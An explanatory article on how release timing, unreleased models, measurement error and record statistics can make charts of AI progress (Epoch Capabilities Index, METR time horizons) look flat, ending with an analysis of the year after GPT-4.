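# Irregular AI model releases, unreleased models and the appearance of a stall

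## How can a chart of AI progress go flat while AI is improving?

Charts of AI progress plot models' test scores against their release dates. They mostly cover models that the public can use, since outsiders can rarely test any others. The shape of the line therefore depends both on how good the models are and on when developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release them. If every developer spends half a year improving its models in private, the chart stays flat for half a year and then jumps when the new models come out. Until then, the flat stretch looks the same as one caused by stalled research.

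### From test scores to a line

To make such a chart, an evaluator tests each model, or gathers results that others have published, and combines each model's results into one score. The evaluator plots each score at the model's release date, then draws a line showing the best score that any model has reached up to each date. This line is the *record series*, which statisticians call a running maximum. It stays level until a newer model beats the best score so far, and it never falls. A *record-setting model* is one that scored higher than every model released before it.

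Six releases from the second half of 2025 illustrate this. Their scores come from data that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, used in September 2026.

| Release date (2025) | Model | Developer | Score | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 150.00 |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 146.93 | 150.00 |
| 7 October | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 150.29 |
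| 13 November | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 149.63 | 150.29 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.06 | 153.06 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 149.97 | 153.06 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored three points higher than anything Anthropic had released before, so a chart of Anthropic's own record (a *lab frontier*) would show a step on 24 November. The model did not raise the record for all developers together (the *industry frontier*), so that chart stays flat on the same date.

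A *release gap* is the time between two successive releases, and a *record gap* is the time between two record-setting ones. Gemini 3 Pro came out five days after GPT-5.1 but 42 days after the previous record-setting model. A *flat stretch* is a period in which the record series rises little or not at all. The 103 days from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro were a flat stretch, because GPT-5 Pro raised the record by only 0.29 points in that time. Epoch AI lists ten models released between those two dates, and nine of them scored below GPT-5.

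GPT-5.1 is also an example of a *point release*, an update between major versions that has a fractional version number. An *internal model* is one that its developer has trained, and may already be using, but has not released. A *restricted release* is available only to organisations the developer selects, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The scores in the table are values of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model ability. No single benchmark, or standard test for AI models, can cover many years of progress, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass it. The ECI therefore combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Few models have taken the same ones, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which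 sets out the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Overlaps make up for the gaps. Suppose several models have taken both benchmark A and benchmark B, and all of them do worse on B. Then B is harder, and a newer model that has taken only B can still go on the same scale as an older one that took only A. The index does this for all models and benchmarks at once, using a formula from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers:

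expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow one. A statistical procedure finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the observed scores. It doesn't use release dates, so changing a model's date moves its point sideways on the chart but not up or down.

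The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the scores the formula predicts, and neither does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two values on the scale, much as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and a score of 160 has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

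Each score comes with a 90% range. Under the current method, the model's true position lies inside that range with 90% probability, given the data and the assumptions behind the formula. For its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI used 500 bootstrap samples, which are refits on resampled data. The two anchor models have no range because every other model's range describes its position relative to them. This doesn't mean that their ability is known exactly. The ranges are wide compared with the usual distance between records. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.48 in June 2026, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. The previous record-setter, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.71, with a range from 159.0 to 164.9. A lead of under one point is weak evidence that one model beat the other, though the overlap doesn't prove a tie, since errors in the scores of neighbouring models may run in the same direction.

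Epoch AI warns that new results may also slightly shift the scores of models whose own data have not changed, because the index fits everything jointly. A chart can therefore look different depending on its *data vintage*, the state of the dataset on a given day. If a later vintage lowered GPT-5 Pro's score by 0.3 points, that model would no longer count as record-setting, and the 42-day gap between records before Gemini 3 Pro would become 103 days.

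The range also doesn't account for the possibility that a single number is the wrong way to describe ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ability is not really a single quantity. They found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores.

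*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so a one-point gain may mean more improvement at one place on a scale than at another. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a ten-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the index. The dispute matters when the record rises slowly, because a small step on the index might be a large one in another unit. It matters less when nobody has beaten the record, because the record is then flat on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

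### METR's time horizon

The other main measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times experts on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that links the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than the human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks in use in mid-2026. Lower estimates are also imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6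 was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the time they take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

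The two measures mostly agree. In a linear fit by Ho and colleagues, their ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points on it corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon.

### Four dates for one model

Both charts place a model at its release date, but a chart could use at least four different dates. The earliest is the end of *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Further training and testing follow. The second date is first internal use, when the developer's staff start using the model for their work. A restricted release may come next, though many models don't have one. The last is general release, when any customer can use the model. The *release lag* is the time from a stated internal milestone, either the end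 of pretraining or first internal use, to public release.

Take an invented model that scores 160 on the ECI, in a year when the standing record is 155 and dates from 1 January.

| Date given to the new model | Months the record stays at 155 | Rate of progress between the two records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February (end of pretraining) | 1 | 60 points a year |
| 1 April (first internal use) | 3 | 20 points a year |
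| 1 June (restricted release) | 5 | 12 points a year |
| 1 September (general release) | 8 | 7.5 points a year |

Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. So the same model is evidence of either unusually fast progress or a slowdown to about half the normal rate, depending on the date.

The February figure is too high, because the score of 160 belongs to the finished model and pretraining alone had not produced it. A less obvious flaw is that the table dates the new model by the end of its pretraining but the old one by its release. If the earlier model had also taken seven months from the end of pretraining to general release, dating both by pretraining would move both points seven months earlier and leave the eight-month gap between them unchanged. A constant release lag therefore delays a public chart without making it flatter. If the earlier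 model had taken only three months, however, pretraining of the two models would have ended four months apart, and the public chart would show a gap of eight months. The longer lag would account for all four extra months of flatness.

Chart-makers do face such choices. Epoch AI's data give the model labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" a release date of 25 January 2024. That date made no difference to the record, since the model scored just below it. Restricted releases are harder to handle. METR lists a measurement for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI's September 2026 data do not list the model among the record-setters.

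### Three readings of a flat stretch

When a chart of record AI results goes flat, progress may have slowed, so that developers had no better models even in private. Alternatively, developers may have had better models that they didn't release, or they may have released better models whose improvements the measure didn't detect.

A chart can miss progress because a new model hasn't been measured. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and skips some models altogether. In mid-2026, its page still listed GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. A correction can also flatten the end of a line, even though the models themselves haven't changed. METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated its results, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

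A chart of AI progress can go flat because developers have not released their better models, but the chart alone cannot distinguish this from a real slowdown. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the year after GPT-4, the ECI record rose by a third of a point. In the summer of 2026, the record did not rise after Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell short of it by 1.4 and 0.9 points. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index by November, but a reader in August could not have known from the chart that this would happen.

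The height of the next record can help show whether research stalled or developers just stopped releasing models. Suppose the record had been rising 14 points a year and then stayed flat for six months. If developers kept improving their models but released none of them, the next record should be about seven points above the last one, back on the old trend line. If research stood still and then resumed at its former pace, the record should start climbing again from where it stopped and remain half a year behind the old line. This test can mislead, because a burst of fast progress after a real pause would also produce a jump. It also can't be used until the next record arrives. Until then, the evidence has to come from the developers, who know when they finished training their newest models and how those models score.

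## What does recording only the best result do to steady progress?

Suppose the ability of the best private model rises by the same amount every day. The record series will still be a staircase, with one flat stretch for each gap between releases.

### The staircase

Let ability rise at a constant rate of g points a year, and let a single developer release its newest model every T years, as soon as that model is ready. Between releases the record stays level while private ability keeps rising. This gives:

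rise in the record at each release = g × T

average shortfall of the record = g × T / 2

average delay of the record = T / 2

The shortfall is the gap between the best private model's score and the record. It is zero on release day and grows steadily to gT just before the next release, so it averages gT/2. Progress of gT/2 points takes T/2 years, so the record is on average T/2 years out of date. A constant release lag adds its own length to this delay.

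At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, releases every two months raise the record by 2.3 points each. The record is then on average 1.2 points too low and one month out of date. Even this regular schedule makes short-term growth look uneven. A three-month window contains either one release or two, so anyone who measures growth over three months will get about 9 or 19 points a year rather than 14.

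The next table adds a single gap of six months. All figures are points gained since the start of the year.

| Month | Private ability | Record with a release every two months | Record with no release between months 4 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

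The release in month 10 raises the record by seven points, as much as three ordinary releases together. Underlying progress is a steady 14 points a year, but an observer would find no growth between months 4 and 9, then growth of 37 points a year between months 9 and 12. The long gap also raises the record's average delay over the year from one month to two.

### Why a random day tends to fall in a long gap

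In the schedule with the long gap, the four gaps between releases last two, two, six and two months, a mean of three months. But the six-month gap takes up half the year, so someone who looks at the chart on a random day has an even chance of landing in it. The average length of the gap they land in is (2×2 + 2×2 + 6×6 + 2×2) / 12, or four months.

The same reasoning works for any set of gaps. A gap's share of the days is proportional to its length, so long gaps count for more:

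average gap experienced = E[T²] / E[T] = mean gap + (variance of the gaps / mean gap)

E stands for the average over all gaps. The result equals the mean if all the gaps are the same length and is larger otherwise. Probability theorists call this the inspection paradox. The same thing happens at bus stops, where more passengers arrive during the long intervals between buses than during the short ones.

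The same formula applies to the gaps between records. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, 18 models set an overall record between March 2023 and June 2026.

| Release date | Model | Score | Rise in the record | Days since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | – | – |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 | 0.32 | 352 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.61 | 1.10 | 40 |
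| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.80 | 1.19 | 34 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.64 | 84 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
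| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

The 17 gaps total 1,183 days, so the mean gap is 70 days. The squares of the gaps total 176,381, and dividing by 1,183 gives an average gap experienced of 149 days, more than twice the mean. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first gap, which covers 30% of the days. That gap also depends on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. Without the first gap, the mean is 52 days and the average gap experienced is 63. On a random day after February 2024, the standing record was on average about a month old and would last about another month.

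Claude Fable 5's own record lasted longer than that. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 2 September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), which makes a gap of 85 days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out within two days of Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Adding the 85-day gap to the 16 gaps since February 2024 raises the mean to 54 days and the average gap experienced to 65. Adding the short gap between the two September models then lowers the mean to 51 days but leaves the average gap experienced at 65, because hardly anyone looked at the chart during that gap. The mean is therefore a poor guide to how flat the chart usually looks.

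The table also shows a limit of the staircase model. The longest gaps would end in the largest rises if ability rose steadily, but the 352-day gap ended in a rise of 0.32 points and the 16-day gap in a rise of 2.43. Across the twelve gaps after o1-mini, the correlation between a gap's length and the rise at its end is only 0.28, and without o1 it is −0.25. A typical rise in this period was about two points, no larger than the uncertainty in a single score, and the models came from three developers whose abilities differed. So the staircase is useful for averages and long gaps, but the size of one ordinary step is weak evidence about progress in the months before it.

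### What a lucky score does

Errors in the scores can lengthen a flat stretch as well. Suppose that a model's true ability lies exactly on the trend, but that its measured score is e points too high. Later models, if their own scores are accurate, must first make up those e points before they can set a record. That takes about

extra wait = e / g

years. At 14 points a year, an error of two points costs 52 days, as long as the mean record gap since February 2024. The true wait runs until the first release after that point. With releases every two months, an error of two points shrinks the next rise from 2.3 points to 0.3. An error of three points hides the next release altogether, and the record stays flat for four months.

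A score can come out too high in several ways. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model needs results on only four benchmarks to enter the index. Developers can also tune a model for particular benchmarks or report only flattering results. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards to reduce the effect of selective reporting, but acknowledges that benchmark tuning can lead it to overestimate some models.

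A record series is especially exposed to such errors because it selects for them. An unlucky score usually sets no record and leaves the line unchanged, but a lucky score stays in the line until another model beats it. If ten models have the same ability, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. At 14 points a year, that equals about 40 days of progress.

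The record's height above the trend line gives a rough idea of how long the next record will take. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line when it came out on 23 April 2026. The line reached the same height in early June, and Claude Fable 5 broke the record on 9 June. That wait is close to the one e/g gives, although the trend was fitted to these same models, so this isn't an independent test. Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above the line, which implied a wait of about two weeks, but its record stood for 85 days.

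A lucky score for Claude Fable 5 doesn't by itself explain that summer's flat stretch. Without that model in Epoch AI's data, the record would be GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71, which neither GPT-5.6 Sol (161.06) nor Claude Opus 5 (161.59) reached. Luck could explain the flat stretch only if both record-setters scored too high relative to the July models, or if the July models scored too low by chance.

### How records behave when nothing improves

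*Record statistics of integrated random walks and the random acceleration process* (2021) credits Chandler, in a paper submitted in June 1952, with the first study of records among independent observations. In the simplest case, every score is an independent draw from the same distribution, so there is no trend and each new model is as likely to be good as any earlier one.

Even then, some models set records. The nth model does so with probability 1/n. The reason, as *Extremes and Records* (2019) explains, is that each of the n scores is equally likely to be the highest, and the newest model is one of the n. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter as long as ties are impossible. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of records, counting the first model as one:

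1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Without a trend, chance would produce an average of 2.9 records among ten models and 5.9 among 200. Epoch AI's data contain roughly 200 models released from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, and 18 of them set records, three times as many as expected by chance. Many of the 200 were small, cheap models that could not have set a record, which makes 18 even harder to explain without progress.

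By the same formula, if progress stopped completely and developers released ten equally able models, measurement error alone would produce about two new records after the first. So a chart that rises by fractions of a point is compatible with a stall.

Waits get very long in this case. Suppose n models have come out and the best of them holds the record. The record survives the next k models with probability n/(n + k), since the best of all n + k models must be among the first n. After 100 models, there is an even chance that the record will survive the next 100. *Records in a changing world* gives an equivalent result for consecutive records. If model number s sets one record and model number t sets the next, the ratio s/t is, for large numbers, equally likely to take any value between zero and one.

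The expected wait is the sum of n/(n + k) over every k from zero upwards. This sum grows without limit, so the expected wait is infinite. Somebody will certainly break the record eventually, but very long waits are common enough to make the average infinite. Wergen (2012) notes in *Records in stochastic processes*, a review of the field, that this holds for the wait after every record, including the first.

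### How records behave when progress is steady

A trend changes this completely. Ballerini and Resnick studied the question in 1985 as a model of sports records in populations of improving athletes. In their model, the score of the nth entrant is

Xₙ = Yₙ + cn

where c is the progress from one entrant to the next and the Yₙ are independent random draws from one distribution. They proved that the probability of a new record settles at a constant level above zero, provided that c is positive and the distribution of Y has a finite mean. Records then keep coming at a steady average rate for ever.

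That rate depends on how large c is compared with the spread of Y. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give the exact answer for the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail at the high end:

probability that the nth model sets a record = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

Here c is in units of the distribution's scale, a measure of its width. As n grows, the probability approaches 1 − e^(−c). Without a trend, all n models are equally likely to be the best, so the newest is the best with probability 1/n. With a trend, a model from i releases ago is only e^(−ci) times as likely as the newest to be the best. Much older models therefore have little effect on the newest model's chance, which levels off instead of falling towards zero.

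Suppose that one serious contender comes out every month and that the scale is two points, giving a standard deviation of about 2.6. The table compares progress at 14 points a year with progress at half that rate.

| Rate of progress | Chance that a given contender sets a record | Average wait between records | Chance of no record in three months | Chance of no record in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
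| 14 points a year | 44% | 2.3 months | 17% | 3% |
| 7 points a year | 25% | 4.0 months | 42% | 17% |

Three months without a record are about two and a half times as likely at the slower rate as at the faster one. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, and someone who already thought a slowdown improbable should still think so. Six months without a record are almost six times as likely at the slower rate, which is stronger evidence.

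These figures assume that contenders came out every month. In the theory, the chance of a new record depends on the number of attempts, not on how much time passes. If developers release nothing for six months, the chance of a new record is zero at either rate of progress, so the flat stretch is no evidence about which rate is right. Interpreting a flat stretch therefore requires knowing how many serious contenders came out during it and how close they came to the record.

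The last two columns of the table multiply the monthly probabilities together. This is exact for the Gumbel distribution, where one record doesn't affect the chance of another, but only approximate for most other distributions with a trend. In simulations with several of those, Franke and colleagues found that a record seemed to make another one immediately afterwards less likely. A lucky score would have this effect, since the next model has to beat it. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, later found that a record can make the next one either more or less likely, depending on the shape of the distribution's tail.

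### Where AI releases break the assumptions

AI developers build on their earlier models, whereas athletes start more or less afresh. If a new training method makes one model unusually good, the next model will probably use it too. The opposite extreme from independent draws is a random walk, in which each score equals the previous score plus a random change. Blackwell submitted the founding paper on the records of random walks in June 1952.

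In a random walk, the expected number of records grows with the square root of n even without a trend, much faster than ln n. After a record, the chance that the next score is also a record is one half, according to *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017), because the walk is already at its highest point and any increase sets a new record. *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error* (2013) found that limited instrument precision and random noise don't change the square-root growth, but each multiplies the number of records by a constant factor, with opposite effects.

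AI progress is probably a mixture of the two. The rule of e/g applies only to the part of a score that later models don't inherit, such as a lucky benchmark result. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, raised the record by 6.6 points in September 2024. Three months later, o1 raised it by another 6.0 points, whereas the next gain would probably have been small if o1-mini's had been luck. Epoch AI treats the arrival of reasoning models as a break in the trend and estimates that non-reasoning models advanced by only 6 points a year. This change of pace violates another assumption of the theory, that c is constant.

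Developers also choose which models to release, often after seeing their scores. A developer will set records with an unusually large share of its releases if it holds back every model that falls short of a rival's, and with a small share if it sells many small, cheap models. It also isn't always clear what counts as a separate attempt. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day with scores three points apart, and it would be odd to treat them as two independent draws.

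Whether a model sets a record depends on the index and on the definition of a record. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and so set no record, while on the ECI it led by two points. Wergen describes a stricter definition, the δ-record, which must beat the previous record by a chosen margin. With a margin of one point, Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 no longer set records, and the first gap grows to 392 days. Excluding that gap, the mean gap is 62 days instead of 52, and the average gap experienced is 81 days instead of 63. The flat stretch of summer 2026 would then begin with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April and last 132 days, if Lee's score for Claude Fable 5.1 is compared directly with the older data. That comparison is slightly risky, because Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162,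 about a point higher than in the data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September.

### Pooling several labs

Pooling all developers' releases into one industry frontier usually shortens the flat stretches. Suppose three equally good labs each release a model every six months, with steady progress and no release lag. If they space their releases evenly, the pooled record rises every two months and is on average one month out of date. If all three release on the same day, the record is on average three months out of date, the same as for one lab. If their schedules are unrelated, the average delay is a month and a half. For m labs that each release every T years, the average delays in these three cases are T/(2m), T/2 and T/(m + 1).

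Real labs aren't equally good. If scores rise by 14 points a year, a lab that trails the leader by three points is 78 days behind, so it can set a record only when the leader's newest model is more than 78 days old. This greatly reduces the benefit of pooling the labs' results. In the 831 days after Claude 3 Opus came out on 29 February 2024, up to and including the release of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI beat its own best score 13 times, Anthropic 11 times and Google 8 times. If all 32 improvements had been industry records, the industry record would have risen every 26 days on average. It actually rose 16 times, or once every 52 days, only slightly more often than OpenAI's own record. OpenAI set 12 of those 16 records and held the overall record on 80% of the days.

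Pooling did more to shorten the longest pauses. Google went 166 days without beating its own record, from an update of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 to Gemini 3 Pro in November. During that time, OpenAI raised the industry record three times. Over the 831 days, Anthropic's longest gap between its own records was 125 days, and the industry's longest gap was 104.

This protection depends on labs pausing at different times, and in 2026 they often moved together. The industry record went unbroken for 85 days that summer, and then two labs broke it within two days. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that in November OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's recent Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Two strong models released almost together, with almost the same score, raise the record hardly more than one would alone.

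Pooling can also hide a real slowdown at the leading lab. Suppose the leader stops improving while a rival two points behind keeps gaining 14 points a year and releases models frequently. The industry frontier stays flat for about 52 days, an ordinary gap between records, and then rises again at the old rate. Only the leader's lab frontier would show that the leader had stopped improving.

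## Was the year after GPT-4 a stall?

The 352 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus are by far the longest flat stretch in Epoch AI's data, and the record score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5.

A year without a new record may have been normal at the time. The index usually leaves out models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark results, but Epoch AI added some of them for an analysis of data up to December 2025. In that dataset, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 led for 364 days before GPT-4 overtook it. GPT-4 raised the record by 7.2 points, whereas Claude 3 Opus raised it by 0.8. The year after GPT-4 may therefore have been unusual for the small rise that ended it, not for its length. However, GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain, ranging from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that any earlier model led for so long.

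### Forecasts at successive dates

Suppose a forecaster drew a straight line from GPT-4 to the latest record-setting model and extended it to 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 raised the record to 150.

| Latest record-setter | Release date (2024) | Score | Points a year since GPT-4 | Forecast for 7 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February | 126.5 | 0.3 | 127.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April | 127.6 | 1.3 | 129.4 |
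| GPT-4o | 13 May | 128.8 | 2.2 | 131.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June | 130.0 | 3.0 | 133.4 |
| o1-mini | 12 September | 136.6 | 7.0 | 142.9 |

Every forecast is too low, and the estimated rate of progress rises about twentyfold in less than seven months. Much of this comes from starting the line at GPT-4. In June 2024, a line from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had a slope of 11.4 points a year and a forecast of 142.9 instead of 133.4.

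Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2024, because the scores are estimates from September 2026, on a scale that Epoch AI set using GPT-5 as a reference point. Forecasters then had only separate benchmarks and their own impressions of the models.

### What people said at the time

Public doubts grew in December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, its competitor to GPT-4. Google's *Introducing Gemini* reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects. But as The Decoder pointed out, Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 with only one of two prompting methods, and did worse with the one OpenAI had used. New Savanna's *Hot take on Google Gemini and GPT-4* (2023) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote on 6 December that Gemini had matched GPT-4 on many measures without pulling far ahead.

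That month, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* that if any company could overtake OpenAI, it should be Google, so an incremental gain was surprising. He guessed that developers were getting diminishing returns from making conventional language models larger, and that further progress might require changes that helped models handle long inputs and reason about abstract concepts.

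Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed. According to The Decoder, he said that many benchmarks had already reached their limits, so real progress could look small. This is a fair point about MMLU, where no score can exceed 100%, but it can't fully explain the flat stretch in the ECI, which combines benchmarks of very different difficulty.

Marcus's *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, published in April 2024, made the most detailed case for a stall. On MMLU, OpenAI's models had improved greatly from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only slightly from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Marcus acknowledged that the last gain might be small partly because scores were nearing the test's ceiling, so the article also looked at Connections, a word puzzle on which models were still far below good human players. Again, the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 was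 large and the next one was modest. Marcus also counted five to seven recent models on a par with GPT-4 and none clearly ahead of it.

The article was partly a reply to the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had written that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus correctly objected that the study behind this figure had measured how fast the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling, not how fast capabilities were growing. A model that matches GPT-4 with half the computing power is an improvement, but it is no more capable than GPT-4.

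In June 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that there had been only "marginal improvements" since GPT-4. Lovely withdrew the claim in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. Lovely now argued that progress had continued, but in technical fields where most users wouldn't notice it. For example, the top score on a verified set of real software problems had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

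These claims were better as descriptions than as forecasts. Epoch AI's later scores put the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 only 1.4 points above GPT-4, in line with the modest gain Marcus saw. But Marcus also suggested that a wall might finally be near, and the record score rose by nine points in the next five months. Timothy B. Lee's guess was a better forecast because it concerned one method of improvement, and the reasoning models that followed were roughly the kind of change he had called for.

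### Was GPT-4's score too high?

If GPT-4's score is too high, the chart understates the progress that followed. This is possible, since GPT-4's 90% range is 120.8 to 130.1 and Claude 3 Opus's is 122.1 to 128.9. If the two errors are independent, the true difference between the models could be anything from about −5 to +6 points. So the data don't rule out progress of 6 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for non-reasoning models.

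The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, more than four points below the March version. OpenAI may have made the model worse with an update, but a drop that large in three months would be surprising, and the two scores' ranges overlap. If the March version had also scored 121.9, the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 would have set the next record at 126.0, a rise of four points. Epoch AI's data date that model to 25 January 2024, which would shorten the flat stretch from 352 days to 317. METR's data include a version of GPT-4 Turbo dated 6 November, which would shorten it to 237 days. People at the time also thought GPT-4 Turbo was the stronger model. In December 2023, for example, Mowshowitz expected it to still top the leaderboards after Gemini arrived.

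A change of method has since lowered GPT-4's score. Epoch AI switched the index to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. The website Globaia, which redraws Epoch AI's data, now puts GPT-4 at 122. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 under both methods, so the gap between the two models grows from 3.8 points to about 8, and the rate of improvement from 3.0 points a year to 6.3. Globaia is a secondary source and gives only a whole number, but the direction of the change fits the other evidence.

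METR's time horizons offer a check that doesn't depend on the ECI. Epoch AI lists these early METR estimates, in minutes of human working time:

| Model | Release date | Time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 | 2.5–9.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 8.6 | 4.2–16.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 January 2024 | 5.4 | 2.8–9.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 6.4 | 2.9–12.9 |
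| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 6.6 | 3.2–12.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 18.7 | 9.5–34.4 |

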